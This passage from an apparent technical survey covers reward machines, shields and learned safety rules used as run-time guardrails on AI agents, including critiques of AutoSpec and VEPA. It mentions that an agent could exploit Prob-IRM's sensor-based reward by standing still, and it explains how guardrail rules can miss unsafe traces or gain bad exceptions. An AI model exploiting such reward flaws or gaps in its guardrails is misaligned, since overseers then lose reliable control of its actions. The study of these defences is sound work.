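OfficeWorld, a common test environment, is a 9-by-12 grid in which an agent moves up, down, left or right. In one task, the agent must fetch coffee and then reach the office without stepping on a decoration, which would break the decoration and end the attempt. The agent earns a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise. It cannot tell from its position alone whether it has collected the coffee, so at the office door it cannot know whether to go in or turn back.

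Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and others introduced in 2018, solve this with a finite automaton. The automaton for the coffee task has four states, and events move it from one to another:

```
start       -- coffee, not office ------>  has coffee
start       -- coffee and office ------->  success
start       -- decoration, not coffee -->  failure
has coffee  -- office ------------------>  success
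has coffee  -- decoration, not office -->  failure
```

If no arrow applies, the state stays the same. The second arrow covers grids where the coffee and the office share a cell, and the conditions with "not" prevent two arrows from applying at once. Suppose the agent observes nothing, then coffee, then nothing for two steps, and then the office. The automaton stays at the start, moves to "has coffee", stays there for two steps and ends in success.

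The automaton serves as memory because the agent chooses each action from its position and the current automaton state together. It also supplies the reward, which is 1 on any arrow into success and 0 on the others. One way to train the agent is to estimate $Q_u(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ at position $s$ in automaton state $u$. After each step, training moves this estimate towards

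$$r(u,u') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{u'}(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ and $u'$ are the new position and automaton state, $r(u,u')$ is the reward on the arrow, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A single step can update the estimates for every automaton state. If the agent enters the office without coffee, it earns nothing, but the same step would have earned 1 in the state "has coffee", so training can update that estimate too. Toro Icarte and others proved that this method converges to an optimal policy when the estimates are stored in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks.

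The automaton can also reward partial progress. The extra reward for moving from $u$ to $u'$ is $\gamma\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$, where $\Phi(u)$ is the number of automaton states minus the distance from $u$ to success. Extra rewards of this form leave the best policies unchanged, but the choice of distance affects how quickly the agent learns. If distance means the longest route, $\Phi$ is 2 at the start and 3 at "has coffee". With $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra reward for picking up the coffee is 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. If distance means the shortest route, both states are one arrow from success, so $\Phi$ is 3 in both and the extra reward is 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03.

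### Learning the automaton from the agent's attempts

Writing a reward machine by hand requires already knowing the structure of the task. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) presented ISA in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*. ISA uses ILASP to learn a subgoal automaton while the agent trains. Subgoal automata are similar to reward machines and have explicit success and failure states.

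The user gives ISA a list of events that the agent can detect. Each attempt produces a trace, the sequence of events observed. A goal trace ends with the task complete, a dead-end trace ends in failure, and an incomplete trace stops before either. An automaton fits the traces if goal traces end in its success state, dead-end traces end in its failure state, and incomplete traces end in neither.

1. The agent acts at random until it first completes the task.
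2. ILASP looks for an automaton that fits the example traces. If none exists with the current number of states, ISA adds a state and tries again, so the result has the fewest states possible.
3. The agent trains with the new automaton.
4. When a trace contradicts the automaton, ISA ends the attempt, adds the trace to the examples and returns to the second step.

Suppose the first goal trace is coffee followed by the office. A single arrow to success, labelled "office", fits this trace. But when the agent goes straight to the office, the automaton moves to success before the task is complete. After this incomplete trace is added, ILASP can relabel the arrow "coffee", but then the automaton moves to success as soon as the agent picks up the coffee. No single arrow fits all three traces, so ISA adds a state, and ILASP finds the route through "has coffee".

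ILASP learns each arrow by learning when it does not apply. With readable names, the first arrow of the coffee automaton becomes two rules:

```
blocked(start, has_coffee, T) :- not observed(coffee, T), step(T).
blocked(start, has_coffee, T) :- observed(office, T), step(T).
```

*Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019) uses the negative form so that an arrow can have any number of conditions. In OfficeWorld, an arrow can require, exclude or ignore each of eight events, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 possible labels. ILASP can build all of them from 16 rules, each with one event condition.

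ISA can relearn the automaton only a finite number of times if the right one is among those the user permits. Each new automaton must be consistent with every earlier counterexample, so ISA never learns a rejected automaton again, and there are only finitely many to try. In the experiments, automata could have at most one arrow from one state to another and no loops, which is a language bias. An automaton without loops cannot describe a task in which the agent spills the coffee and has to go back for more.

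### Results and the cost of relearning

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested ISA in three environments. In OfficeWorld, each agent trained on 50 random grids. CraftWorld has larger grids, where the agent visits materials and tools in a given order. In WaterWorld, the agent steers a ball into moving balls of particular colours. The agents used neural networks in WaterWorld and tables in the other two environments.

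The table gives averages over the runs that finished, out of 20 runs per task. ILASP had two hours to learn each automaton.

| Task | States needed | Example traces | Total ILASP time | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeWorld: coffee | 4 | 8.7 | 0.4 seconds | 0 |
| OfficeWorld: coffee and mail | 6 | 29.0 | 19 seconds | 0 |
| OfficeWorld: visit A, B, C and D in order | 6 | 54.9 | 163 seconds | 0 |
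| CraftWorld: make a plank | 3 | 4.4 | 0.2 seconds | 0 |
| CraftWorld: make an axe | 7 | 46.6 | 50 minutes | 4 |
| CraftWorld: get a gem | 8 | 116.8 | 103 minutes | 9 |
| WaterWorld: red, green, blue | 4 | 26.9 | 4 seconds | 0 |
| WaterWorld: red, green, blue, cyan | 5 | 61.4 | 112 seconds | 0 |

When ILASP finished in time, the agents eventually earned about as much reward as agents given a handwritten automaton from the start. They sometimes took longer to get there, most noticeably on the task of visiting A, B, C and D. The time needed to find an automaton rises steeply with its size, partly because intermediate states have no natural order. The gem automaton has six of these states, which can be numbered in 720 ways, so ISA adds constraints that leave only one numbering.

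The agent also loses some of what it has learned when the automaton is relearned. The estimates $Q_u$ for one automaton state depend on those for the next, so ISA discards them all when the automaton changes. Another training method learns a separate policy for each arrow and a controller that chooses between them. When the automaton changes, this method keeps the policies and replaces only the controller. In one run of the coffee task, ISA learned an automaton around episode 300, and the agent with separate policies recovered sooner than the one using $Q_u$. However, this method does not in general find the best overall policy, because each separate policy is trained only to reach its own subgoal.

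Most of the examples came from attempts that had not succeeded. The gem task needed about one goal trace on average and 116 incomplete ones. The examples for visiting A, B, C and D included about 15 dead-end traces, and the agent had to break a decoration to produce each one. Breaking decorations is harmless in a simulated office, but an agent in a real office would have to cause accidents to learn a safety rule this way.

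The automaton can also be too permissive. If every route to the office passes the coffee machine, the agent never arrives without coffee in any trace, and ILASP returns an automaton that requires only reaching the office. Training on many random grids reduces this risk, but the learned automaton may still fail in a building whose layout differs from all the training grids.

### Hierarchies of reward machines

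Getting a gem in CraftWorld takes every step needed to make an axe and then one more, but ISA has to learn all eight states from scratch. In a hierarchy of reward machines, which several of the same researchers proposed in 2023, an arrow can call another machine, and the first machine moves on when the second reaches success. If the axe machine is already available, the gem task needs only three new states. ILASP learned the plank automaton, which also has three states, in a fifth of a second, but in a hierarchy the learner must also consider which machines to call.

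The savings grow when machines call other machines repeatedly. Suppose the lowest machine requires two events in order, and each machine above it calls the one below twice. Ten such machines, with three states each, describe a task of 1,024 events, for which a single automaton would need 1,025 states. Reviewers benefit too, because they need to read each machine only once. But a mistake in a shared machine affects every task that uses it.

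### When the agent misreads events

ISA assumes that the agent detects every event correctly. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* presents Prob-IRM, which drops this assumption. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee, and 2 of the 108 cells contain coffee. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that there really is some is

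$$\frac{0.99 \times 2/108}{0.99 \times 2/108 + 0.01 \times 106/108} \approx 0.65.$$

The agent therefore cannot be sure which state the automaton should be in. Prob-IRM gives its neural network a probability for each state, here about 0.35 for "start" and 0.65 for "has coffee". The reward for a step is the rise in the probability of success minus the rise in the probability of failure.

To learn the automaton, Prob-IRM draws ten definite traces from each uncertain one, according to the event probabilities. It also generates traces from the previous automaton, so that rare but valid routes stay among the examples. ILASP may leave any trace uncovered for a penalty proportional to

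$$\frac{k + 0.25\,m}{n},$$

where $k$ is the number of times the trace was drawn, $m$ the number of times it came from the previous automaton, and $n$ the number of examples with the same outcome.

Dividing by $n$ protects rare outcomes, which ILASP might otherwise treat as noise. Without this step, the first automata for the coffee task covered only avoiding decorations, because an untrained agent breaks decorations far more often than it delivers coffee.

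A single contradictory trace may result from a sensor error, so Prob-IRM relearns the automaton only when the automaton's average error over many attempts passes a threshold. It keeps the new automaton only if its ILASP score is better than the old one's. Measuring this error requires certainty about whether each attempt succeeded, failed or remained incomplete.

The main experiments compared Prob-IRM with ISA and with a recurrent network, which has built-in memory but no automaton. The sensors had confidence levels of 100%, 90% and 80%.

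| Method | OfficeWorld | WaterWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Prob-IRM | Solves all three tasks, but less reliably for A, B, C and D at 80% | Solves all three tasks |
| ISA | Works without noise and gets worse with it | The same on two tasks, and fails on the four-colour task even without noise |
| Recurrent network | Does not solve any task consistently | Learns two tasks slowly and makes no progress on the four-colour task |

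Prob-IRM usually came close to a handwritten automaton. ISA failed on the four-colour task because the experiment added contradictory traces in large batches, which made ILASP time out. ISA had learned the same task in 2020 by adding them one at a time, so the failure is weak evidence about the effect of noise.

In most of these experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was unreliable. Results were weaker in harder tests. With sensors at 80% confidence, agents could learn to visit three places in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. When trained classifiers replaced the artificial sensors, the average F1 score was 0.72 for detecting the office and 0.59 for decorations. Even the handwritten automaton then fell short of the best performance, and Prob-IRM did slightly worse. ILASP's share of the running time also rose with noise. It was below 1% on the two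 coffee tasks, but averaged 27% for A, B, C and D at 80% confidence and reached 75% in one run.

Penalties also remove ISA's guarantee that relearning will end. Suppose the agent may visit either A or B. An extra arrow adds 6 points to the total that ILASP minimizes, and the penalties for all examples add up to 10. If half the examples visit each place, ignoring one half adds only 5 points, so ILASP learns an automaton that accepts only A or only B. It can switch between the two as the proportions shift. Early switches need only a few new traces each, but the number needed per switch eventually grows exponentially. Endless switching is therefore unlikely in practice, but the specification still wrongly omits one route.

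Another weakness is that Prob-IRM can reward an agent for standing still, because it treats each repeated sensor report as new evidence. If the agent stays in one cell and the coffee sensor keeps reporting coffee, the probability of "has coffee" rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, although the agent has learned nothing new. A faulty office sensor could raise the probability of success in the same way, which would earn the agent reward. The experiments showed little practical effect from repeated reports, but an agent trained for longer might learn to exploit them.

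### Learning the automaton by gradient

Prob-IRM needs a detector for each event. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, train the detectors and the automaton together, using only the agent's observations and rewards. A network turns each observation into probabilities $p_j$ for a fixed number of unnamed symbols. For each symbol, a table $T_j$ gives the probability of moving from each automaton state to each other state. If the row vector $q$ holds the current state probabilities, the next ones are

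$$q' = \sum_j p_j\,(q\,T_j).$$

Another table turns the state probabilities into a predicted reward. Every operation is differentiable, so training can adjust all the tables and the network to predict the observed rewards. A setting called temperature pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so that the model behaves more like an ordinary automaton.

Dewidar and Umili tested the method on navigation tasks, with either coordinates or 64-by-64-pixel images as observations. It generally earned more reward than recurrent networks, especially when the agent had to avoid certain items at all times. They suggest that an immediate penalty for touching a forbidden item makes these tasks easier to learn. The reward was similar whether the automaton had 5 or 30 states.

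The method needs neither event detectors nor a symbolic search, but it is less useful for writing a specification. A reviewer cannot interpret an arrow labelled "symbol 3" until someone works out what the network detects as symbol 3. An automaton with 30 states and 5 symbols also has 4,500 transition probabilities. The published results measure reward, not whether people can understand the automaton. Dewidar and Umili gave the system the correct number of symbols, which a designer facing a new task would not know. ILASP returns a smaller automaton with named events, but it requires those events as input.

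### Rules that advise a planner

Learned rules can also guide an agent's choice of action directly. Meli, Castellini and Farinelli did this for agents that plan with incomplete information. They recorded a planner's probability estimates about its surroundings and the actions it chose, translated the records into logic, and used ILP to learn rules that recommend actions. In Rocksample, one of their test problems, a rover is given the locations of the rocks but not which ones are valuable. A rule might recommend sampling a rock if its estimated probability of being valuable is at least 80%.

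The planner prioritizes recommended actions, so it spends less time on poor ones. It can still choose other actions, which limits the harm from a bad rule but means the rules provide no guarantees. Because the rules are learned from a planner's choices, they may reproduce its mistakes. The downstream system here is a planner, not a neural network, although similar advice could steer a neural agent's exploration.

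### Faults in the reward

In ISA, the environment labels attempts as successes or failures, so the learned automaton describes what the environment rewards, which may differ from what people want. If the designer of the coffee task forgets to end the attempt when a decoration breaks, an agent that tramples decorations on its way to the office still produces goal traces, and the smallest automaton that fits them leaves decorations out. Further attempts cannot correct the omission, because every trace fits the automaton without them.

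A reviewer who reads the automaton has a good chance of noticing that no arrow leads to failure. To fix this, the reviewer has to correct the signal that labels the traces. An arrow added by hand would last only until the agent next broke a decoration. The automaton would then move to failure while the attempt continued, and ISA would treat this as a contradiction and learn a new automaton without the arrow.

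A missing event can cause trouble even if the signal is right, as a missing predicate did in the file task. Suppose an attempt fails when the agent bumps into a person, but the list has no event for people. Identical traces can then have different outcomes, which no automaton can fit. ISA would keep adding states until ILASP ran out of time, whereas Prob-IRM could incur the penalty for not fitting the dead-end traces and learn an automaton that ignores collisions.

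Even with a correct automaton, breaking a decoration only reduces the agent's reward, so the agent may still step on one. Preventing this requires a separate check on each action.

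## Learned rules as run-time checks on an agent's actions

A run-time check can block a dangerous action even if the agent didn't learn to avoid it in training, as long as nothing bypasses the check and its predicates are correct. A typical rule for a language-model agent has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before the agent runs a command, a small program tests the condition `deletes, not temporary`. If the condition holds, the program refuses the command or asks a person to approve it.

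### Single actions and their consequences

A rule about a single action may not prevent a danger that arises a step later. Suppose a robot stands next to an icy tile with lava beyond it. Once on the ice, the robot has a 0.1 chance of sliding into the lava before it gets off, whatever it does. The rule "do not step into lava" permits the step onto the ice, and no rule can remove the danger after that.

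A shield avoids this by using a model of the environment, which gives the probability of each outcome of each action in each state. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a tool that computes the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Here $V(s')$ is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from $s'$ if the agent makes the safest choices from then on. Stepping onto the ice always leads to the icy tile, where $V$ is 0.1, so the risk of the step is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield blocks the step while the robot still has safer options.

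A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. If every available action exceeds the risk threshold, it permits only the least risky ones. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any action that is too risky. This works with every training method but can distort what the agent learns.

If a shield's threshold is zero, an agent that starts in a state with no unavoidable risk will never reach an unsafe state, provided the model is correct. A threshold above zero gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits only the risk of each action, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. For example, a shield with a threshold of 0.01 lets an agent take a separate 1% risk 100 times, which gives a 63% chance of at least one accident.

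Pranger and Könighofer tested shields on small grids. In one, an agent had to avoid a moving opponent, and the shield was based on the assumption that the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent. With the shield's threshold set to zero, the agent quickly learned to reach its goal and kept avoiding the opponent. Without a shield, the opponent caught the agent more and more often as training went on.

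The guarantee depends on an accurate model, and the tool handles only small state spaces because it lists every state. Nobody has a comparable model for a language-model agent that can run any program and contact any server. ILP could learn which states count as unsafe, but that would not supply the probabilities. Developers of such agents therefore mostly rely on rules about single actions.

### How AutoSpec repairs expert rules

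*AutoSpec*, which is unrelated to a network-verification tool of the same name, uses ILP to improve safety rules that experts have written. Each example is a trace of one session of an agent's work. People label the whole trace as safe or unsafe and don't have to identify the action that caused the harm. The rules apply to single events, and the system classifies a trace as unsafe if any rule fires on any event.

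The user also supplies a library of 16 to 24 predicates for each domain, such as whether a command involves a system file or a robot is near a danger zone. Each predicate is a small handwritten program. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It runs the current rules on the labelled traces and collects their mistakes. A false positive is a safe trace that the rules flag, and a false negative is an unsafe trace that they miss.
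2. ILASP looks for the simplest combination of predicates that holds for the false negatives and for none of the false positives. The system ranks the predicates in this combination by how well they separate the two groups.
3. The system uses the best predicates to generate edited versions of the rules.
4. It scores every version on all the labelled traces and keeps the best one if it improves on the current rules. Otherwise it stops.

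ILASP therefore only proposes predicates, and the system builds the rules from four kinds of edit. Applied to rules about file actions, they would work like this:

| Edit | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | `deletes` becomes `deletes, system` | Flags fewer actions |
| Add an exception | `deletes` becomes `deletes, not temporary` | Flags fewer actions |
| Remove a condition | `deletes, system` becomes `deletes` | Flags more actions |
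| Add a rule | `overwrites, system` joins the existing rules | Flags more actions |

Some repairs need several edits at once. A new rule that catches a previously missed unsafe trace may also flag safe traces, so the system can combine the rule with an exception and score the two edits together.

The main worked example starts with a rule that flags every network call. It wrongly flags scripts that download software packages, so the system adds an exception for package managers. It then finds a script that the rule missed, which sent stored credentials to an outside server, and adds a second rule:

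```
unsafe :- network_call, not package_manager.
unsafe :- reads_credentials, external_host.
```

These rules are easy to read, but they apply to one event at a time, so the second rule needs both conditions to hold in the same event. In the example, the script reads the credentials in one step and contacts the server in another. To catch that sequence, someone would have to write a predicate that covers earlier events, such as "has read credentials during this session". *AutoSpec* suggests this approach for properties that depend on history and leaves rules with built-in notions of time to future work.

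The score ranks candidates by F1, which combines missed traces and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of unsafe traces that the rules catch, $FP$ the number of false positives and $FN$ the number of false negatives. Ties go to the candidate with the higher precision, which is the share of flagged traces that really are unsafe. This score may not suit a safety rule. With 100 unsafe traces, rules that miss 10 of them and raise no false alarms score 0.947, while rules that catch all 100 but raise 12 false alarms score 0.943. The system would keep the rules that miss ten unsafe traces.

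### The results on new traces

The evaluation used 291 traces, 191 from agents that run Python code and 100 from simulated household robots. The expert rules flagged too many safe code traces and missed most of the unsafe robot traces.

| Method | Code: F1 | Code: false alarms, misses | Robots: F1 | Robots: false alarms, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.698 | 31, 1 | 0.493 | 0, 35 |
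| Language-model classifier | 0.813 | 0, 12 | 0.881 | 9, 4 |
| *AutoSpec* without ILP | 0.480 | 0, 26 | 0.667 | 0, 26 |
| Random edits | 0.692 | 32, 1 | 0.493 | 0, 35 |
| *AutoSpec* | 0.980 | 2, 0 | 0.933 | 4, 3 |

The claim that the system cuts false positives by up to 94% is based on a drop from 31 false alarms to 2. The classifier saw only five labelled examples of each class, so it used much less of the labelled data.

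These figures do not fit *AutoSpec*'s description of them as results on traces that the system had not used for learning. The robot results cover all 52 unsafe robot traces in the data. For code, the other methods' results imply 38 unsafe traces, while a precision of 0.960 with two false alarms implies 48. The scores of 0.980 and 0.933 also match the system's final scores on its own training traces. They are best treated as measures of how well the rules fit known data.

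A separate experiment gives a better estimate. The system learned from 70% of the traces and then classified the other 30%.

| Domain | F1 on training traces | F1 on new traces | Precision on new traces | Share of new unsafe traces caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.973 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| Robots | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.889 |

These results are good, but the rules missed about one in 12 unsafe code traces and one in nine unsafe robot traces. The robot score is also lower than the classifier's 0.881, although the two scores come from different test traces.

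Even this test was fairly easy. The unsafe code traces came from 25 categories of risk, with up to four traces in each, so a random split will usually put traces from the same category in both the training and test sets. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about new kinds of risk. The safe code traces were written by a language model prompted for harmless operations that resembled the unsafe ones but didn't trigger the security predicates. This may have made the two groups easier to separate with rules built from those predicates.

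Inductive logic programming (ILP) made a large difference on the training traces. In one test, the system started from a rule that never fired and had to improve it for code.

| Version | F1 | Rounds | Candidates scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.98 | 4 | 319 |
| Without ILP | 0.20 | 2 | 197 |
| Only one edit at a time | 0.72 | 10 | 300 |
| Without the step that adds rules for remaining misses | 0.97 | 6 | 677 |

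The claim of up to 4.8 times the F1 of heuristic search comes from the first two rows. The gap was much smaller for robots, with an F1 of 0.933 against 0.758. On a laptop, the complete system took 20 seconds for code and 12 for robots, so it could run every day.

### Labels, scores and proof

*AutoSpec* adapts counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in which a verifier checks a candidate program against a specification for all inputs and returns a counterexample if the program fails. *AutoSpec* also calls its last step verification, but this step only scores candidate rules on the labelled traces. Even a perfect score would therefore not prove that the rules are correct on new traces.

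Another problem is that each label covers a whole trace, so a rule that fires only after the dangerous event still counts as correct. In a robot trace of five events where the fourth is dangerous, for example, the rule could fire only on the fifth. This matters little for the code traces, which average 1.4 events, but it matters more for the robot traces, which average 5.1. The evaluation also replayed recorded events, so it does not show what an agent would do after a rule blocked one of its actions.

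*AutoSpec* proposes to learn from users who approve or reject actions as they work, but it reports no experiment with wrong labels. The design could make such errors more harmful as the rules improve. Suppose the current rules are right about all 200 traces, but people mislabelled five of them. Those five traces then look like the rules' only mistakes, so ILASP has nothing else to learn from. Any edit that fits one of the wrong labels without creating a mismatch with another label raises the score, and the system accepts it. If the wrong label marks a dangerous deletion as safe, the rules could gain an exception for dangerous deletions.

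A reviewer might catch such an exception. In one study, ten people who had developed or deployed machine-learning systems compared the learned rules with the language-model classifier's explanations in four scenarios, rating each from 1 to 5.

| Question | Learned rules | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How easy is it to understand the decision? | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| How easy would it be to improve the system? | 4.83 | 2.73 |
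| How far would you trust it in production? | 4.80 | 2.77 |

The participants clearly preferred the rules, but they saw the correct label in every scenario and did not have to find a faulty rule, so their preference does not show that reviewers can tell when a rule is wrong. People can misread even short, readable rules, as the Prolog students did with a four-clause program.

### Rules proposed by a language model

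A language model can propose rules in place of an ILP system, while a conventional program decides which ones to accept. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich et al., 2026) describes a guardrail that works this way. One language model turns each event into a record with eight fields, including the action, the data, the recipient and the authorization. Each field allows only certain values. A rule lists conditions on these fields and a decision to allow or refuse.

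After each batch of labelled events, a second language model proposes changes to the rules. A checker rejects any version in which two rules could give opposite decisions about the same event, as these two could:

```
refuse if data = confidential and recipient = external
allow  if authorization = granted
```

Both rules apply to an authorized transfer of confidential data to an outside recipient. The checker returns this case to the language model, which must narrow one of the rules. Because every field has a finite list of values, the checker can prove that the rules don't conflict on any event the records can describe, including new ones. *AutoSpec* does not offer such a proof. But the proof shows only that the rules never contradict each other, so a single rule that allows everything would pass.

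The system chooses among the accepted versions by weighing how many old mistakes they repair against how many correct decisions they break. An individual rule then takes effect only once enough labelled events support it. Nguyen and colleagues treat the rule's error rate as unknown and consider all rates equally likely at the start. After $s$ events that agree with the rule and none that contradict it, the probability that its error rate exceeds 5% is

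$$0.95^{\,s+1}.$$

The rule becomes active when this probability falls to one half, which takes 13 supporting events. It takes about 32 if one event contradicts the rule, and about 51 if two do. This is a low bar, because a rule can start blocking or allowing actions while there is still a 49% chance that it is wrong more than one time in 20. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 58 supporting events. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the count may also be too favourable, because the language model may have written the rule to fit some of the same events. They suggest counting only later events as a stricter alternative.

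The guardrail was tested on a mixture of three benchmarks. The system had to decide about each batch first, and then saw labels for half of it. The F1 scores here are averages of the scores for allowing and refusing.

| Method | Final F1 | Previously correct decisions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *VEPA* | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| LiSA, which keeps a policy in plain language | 0.80 | 8.5% |
| RIPPER, a classical rule learner | 0.79 | 12.7% |
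| AGrail, which keeps a safety checklist in plain language | 0.78 | 7.5% |
| Hoeffding tree, which learns decision rules from a stream of data | 0.76 | 6.6% |

The comparison did not include an ILP system, so it does not show whether a language model proposes better rules than ILASP or FastLAS would. The F1 scores cover only events to which one of *VEPA*'s active rules applied, which by the end were about 80% to 89% of events, depending on the benchmark. When a language model decided the remaining events, the combined system still did better than the others. On data this evenly balanced, an F1 of 0.86 means roughly one decision in seven was wrong.

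Unlike *AutoSpec*, *VEPA* includes a test with wrong labels. When Nguyen and colleagues flipped each label with a probability of 10%, the system's final score fell to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for AGrail and 0.76 for LiSA. In a separate test, the check for conflicts contributed more than the requirement for evidence. Removing the checker lowered F1 by 0.13, while letting every accepted rule take effect immediately lowered it by 0.03.

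Missing information can make a rule apply wrongly, as it can with `not` in a logic program. If the first language model cannot tell how sensitive some data are, it enters "unknown". A rule that allows a transfer when the sensitivity is "not confidential" would then apply, unless the rule also excludes "unknown". The first language model can also misread an event, and Nguyen and colleagues limit their guarantees to what happens after it has produced the record.

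### Constraints mined from demonstrations

Both *AutoSpec* and *VEPA* need examples of unsafe behaviour, but records of skilled work may contain none. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) learns limits on movement from recordings of people driving cars or steering robots. It creates the missing examples by altering the recordings, for instance by raising the speed or reducing the distance to other people. Each alteration reflects a judgement about which direction is worse, and the data determine where the limit lies.

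The learned constraint is a formula in signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities may change over time. One part of it requires the clearance around the robot to be at least 0.48 metres at all times. Another requires at least 0.6 metres unless three or more people are nearby. Robustness is the margin by which a recording satisfies such a formula. For the first requirement, a recording with a smallest clearance of 0.60 metres has a robustness of 0.12, and one with a smallest clearance of 0.40 metres has a robustness of −0.08. A language model proposes formulas, and an evolutionary search favours short formulas that the original recordings satisfy by a wide margin and the altered recordings do not.

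The constraint then serves as a shield, which predicts the next five steps for each action available to the agent. If the agent's choice would break the constraint and a person or vehicle is close, the shield replaces it with the action that has the highest predicted robustness. The shield therefore checks further ahead than a rule about one action, but unlike a model-based shield, it does not calculate the risk of every possible future.

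Nukapotula and colleagues tested it on three networks in simulation.

| Network and measure | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network: collisions | 14 | 4 |
| Driving network: driving score | 62.96 | 65.61 |
| First navigation network: attempts ended by a collision | 38.1% | 18.5% |
| First navigation network: successful attempts | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| Second navigation network: attempts ended by a collision | 30.1% | 5.2% |
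| Second navigation network: successful attempts | 32.1% | 32.7% |

The shield prevented many collisions without retraining and with little loss of performance. However, the constraint describes danger quite inaccurately. It flagged only 52% of 1,696 contacts with people in the simulator, and it also flagged 22% of periods without contact. The shield may do better than the 52% suggests because it has several chances to intervene as the agent approaches someone.

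Including the altered recordings in the search raised the resulting formula's rejection rate from 0% to 46% for altered recordings in the category that was hardest to detect. Varying the sizes of the alterations by a factor of 16 changed the learned limits by a median of only 0.6%. But designers have to anticipate each kind of danger. When the researchers left out every alteration related to crowd density, the system lost 96% of the detection that those alterations had provided.

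Nukapotula and colleagues state that their guarantees are relative to the mined constraint, which may reflect bad habits of the people recorded. The system also ran on a real robot in an office, but a simple distance monitor triggered the changes of plan in those runs, so they do not test the learned constraint.

### Rules translated from written policy

If an organization already has a written policy, translating it into rules is more direct than learning rules from labelled actions. The translated rules could also serve as the expert rules that *AutoSpec* needs to start from.

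*SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract rules from regulations and company policies. When a web agent proposes an action, the guardrail finds the relevant rules, uses language models and other tools to decide whether each predicate is true, and runs code to check the rules. The rules have learned weights, so an action can break one rule and still pass if not taking it would break others with more weight. The weights make the guardrail more tolerant of badly translated rules, but also mean that no single rule is a firm prohibition.

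On recorded sessions, the guardrail was about 91% accurate, raised false alarms on 4.8% of safe sessions, and identified 90.1% of the rules that agents had broken. The results were weaker when it supervised an agent at work. Among the tasks that the agent completed on GitLab, a site for software projects, the share that complied with the policy rose from 22.8% to only 50.7%.

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a chatbot's answers. A language model estimates the probability that each predicate is true, and the logic program combines the estimates. Suppose an answer counts as unsafe if the request is harmful and the answer contains harmful instructions. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the rule holds with probability 0.56, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the system recommends refusing or rewriting the answer. A small change in an estimate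 can change the outcome. If both probabilities are 0.7, the result is 0.49 and this rule does not trigger a change.

In a test with 450 requests, the guardrail reduced harmful answers to unsafe requests from 22.0% to 0.5% but raised unnecessary refusals of safe requests from 2.0% to 14.4%. A language model that judged the answers without separate rules allowed more harmful answers (6.0%) but caused fewer unnecessary refusals (5.2%). Increasing the number of predicates from 4 to 16 reduced both kinds of error, while a further increase to 24 changed neither. Chatterji and colleagues wrote the policies by hand with help from another language model.

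## Verifying a trained network against a learned specification

A run-time check tests each action as the agent proposes it, whereas a verifier checks the network before deployment. The verifier takes an input region and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region, including untested ones. It returns a proof or a counterexample, or it runs out of time.

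### Proving a rule about a small network

Suppose a symbolic learner has returned the rule "if x is between 3 and 5, the output is at least 1", and the network to be verified is $f(x) = \max(0, x-1) - 0.5$. The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, called a ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

The simplest method pushes the whole range of inputs through the network one step at a time.

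| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 3 | 5 |
| $x-1$ | 2 | 4 |
| $\max(0,x-1)$ | 2 | 4 |
| $\max(0,x-1)-0.5$ | 1.5 | 3.5 |

No output is below 1.5, so the rule holds for every input between 3 and 5. This is a basic form of abstract interpretation, which replaces single numbers with ranges or other shapes that are sure to contain every possible value.

The ranges can be too wide to prove a true rule. The network $g(x) = \max(0,x) - \max(0,x-1)$ equals 1 for every $x$ between 3 and 5. But its first term ranges from 3 to 5 and its second from 2 to 4, so interval arithmetic allows any output from −1 to 3. It treats the two terms as independent, even though both depend on the same $x$.

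Deductive verification avoids this problem. It writes the network as a set of equations, adds the negation of the rule and looks for a solution, much as resolution does for a logic program. For $f$, the solver looks for an x between 3 and 5 with an output below 1. The ReLU splits the search into two cases. If x is at most 1, it is outside the range. If x is greater than 1, the output is x − 1.5, which is below 1 only if x is below 2.5, also outside the range. Neither case has a solution, so the rule holds.

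Now suppose that people actually need an output of at least 1 whenever x is at least 2, but the learner set the limit at 3 because it had no examples below that. The network outputs 0.5 at x = 2 and stays below 1 until x reaches 2.5. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover these inputs. If the limit were corrected to 2, the solver could return x = 2 as a counterexample. Learned rules are likely to contain such errors because examples only loosely determine numerical limits.

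### The size of network a verifier can handle

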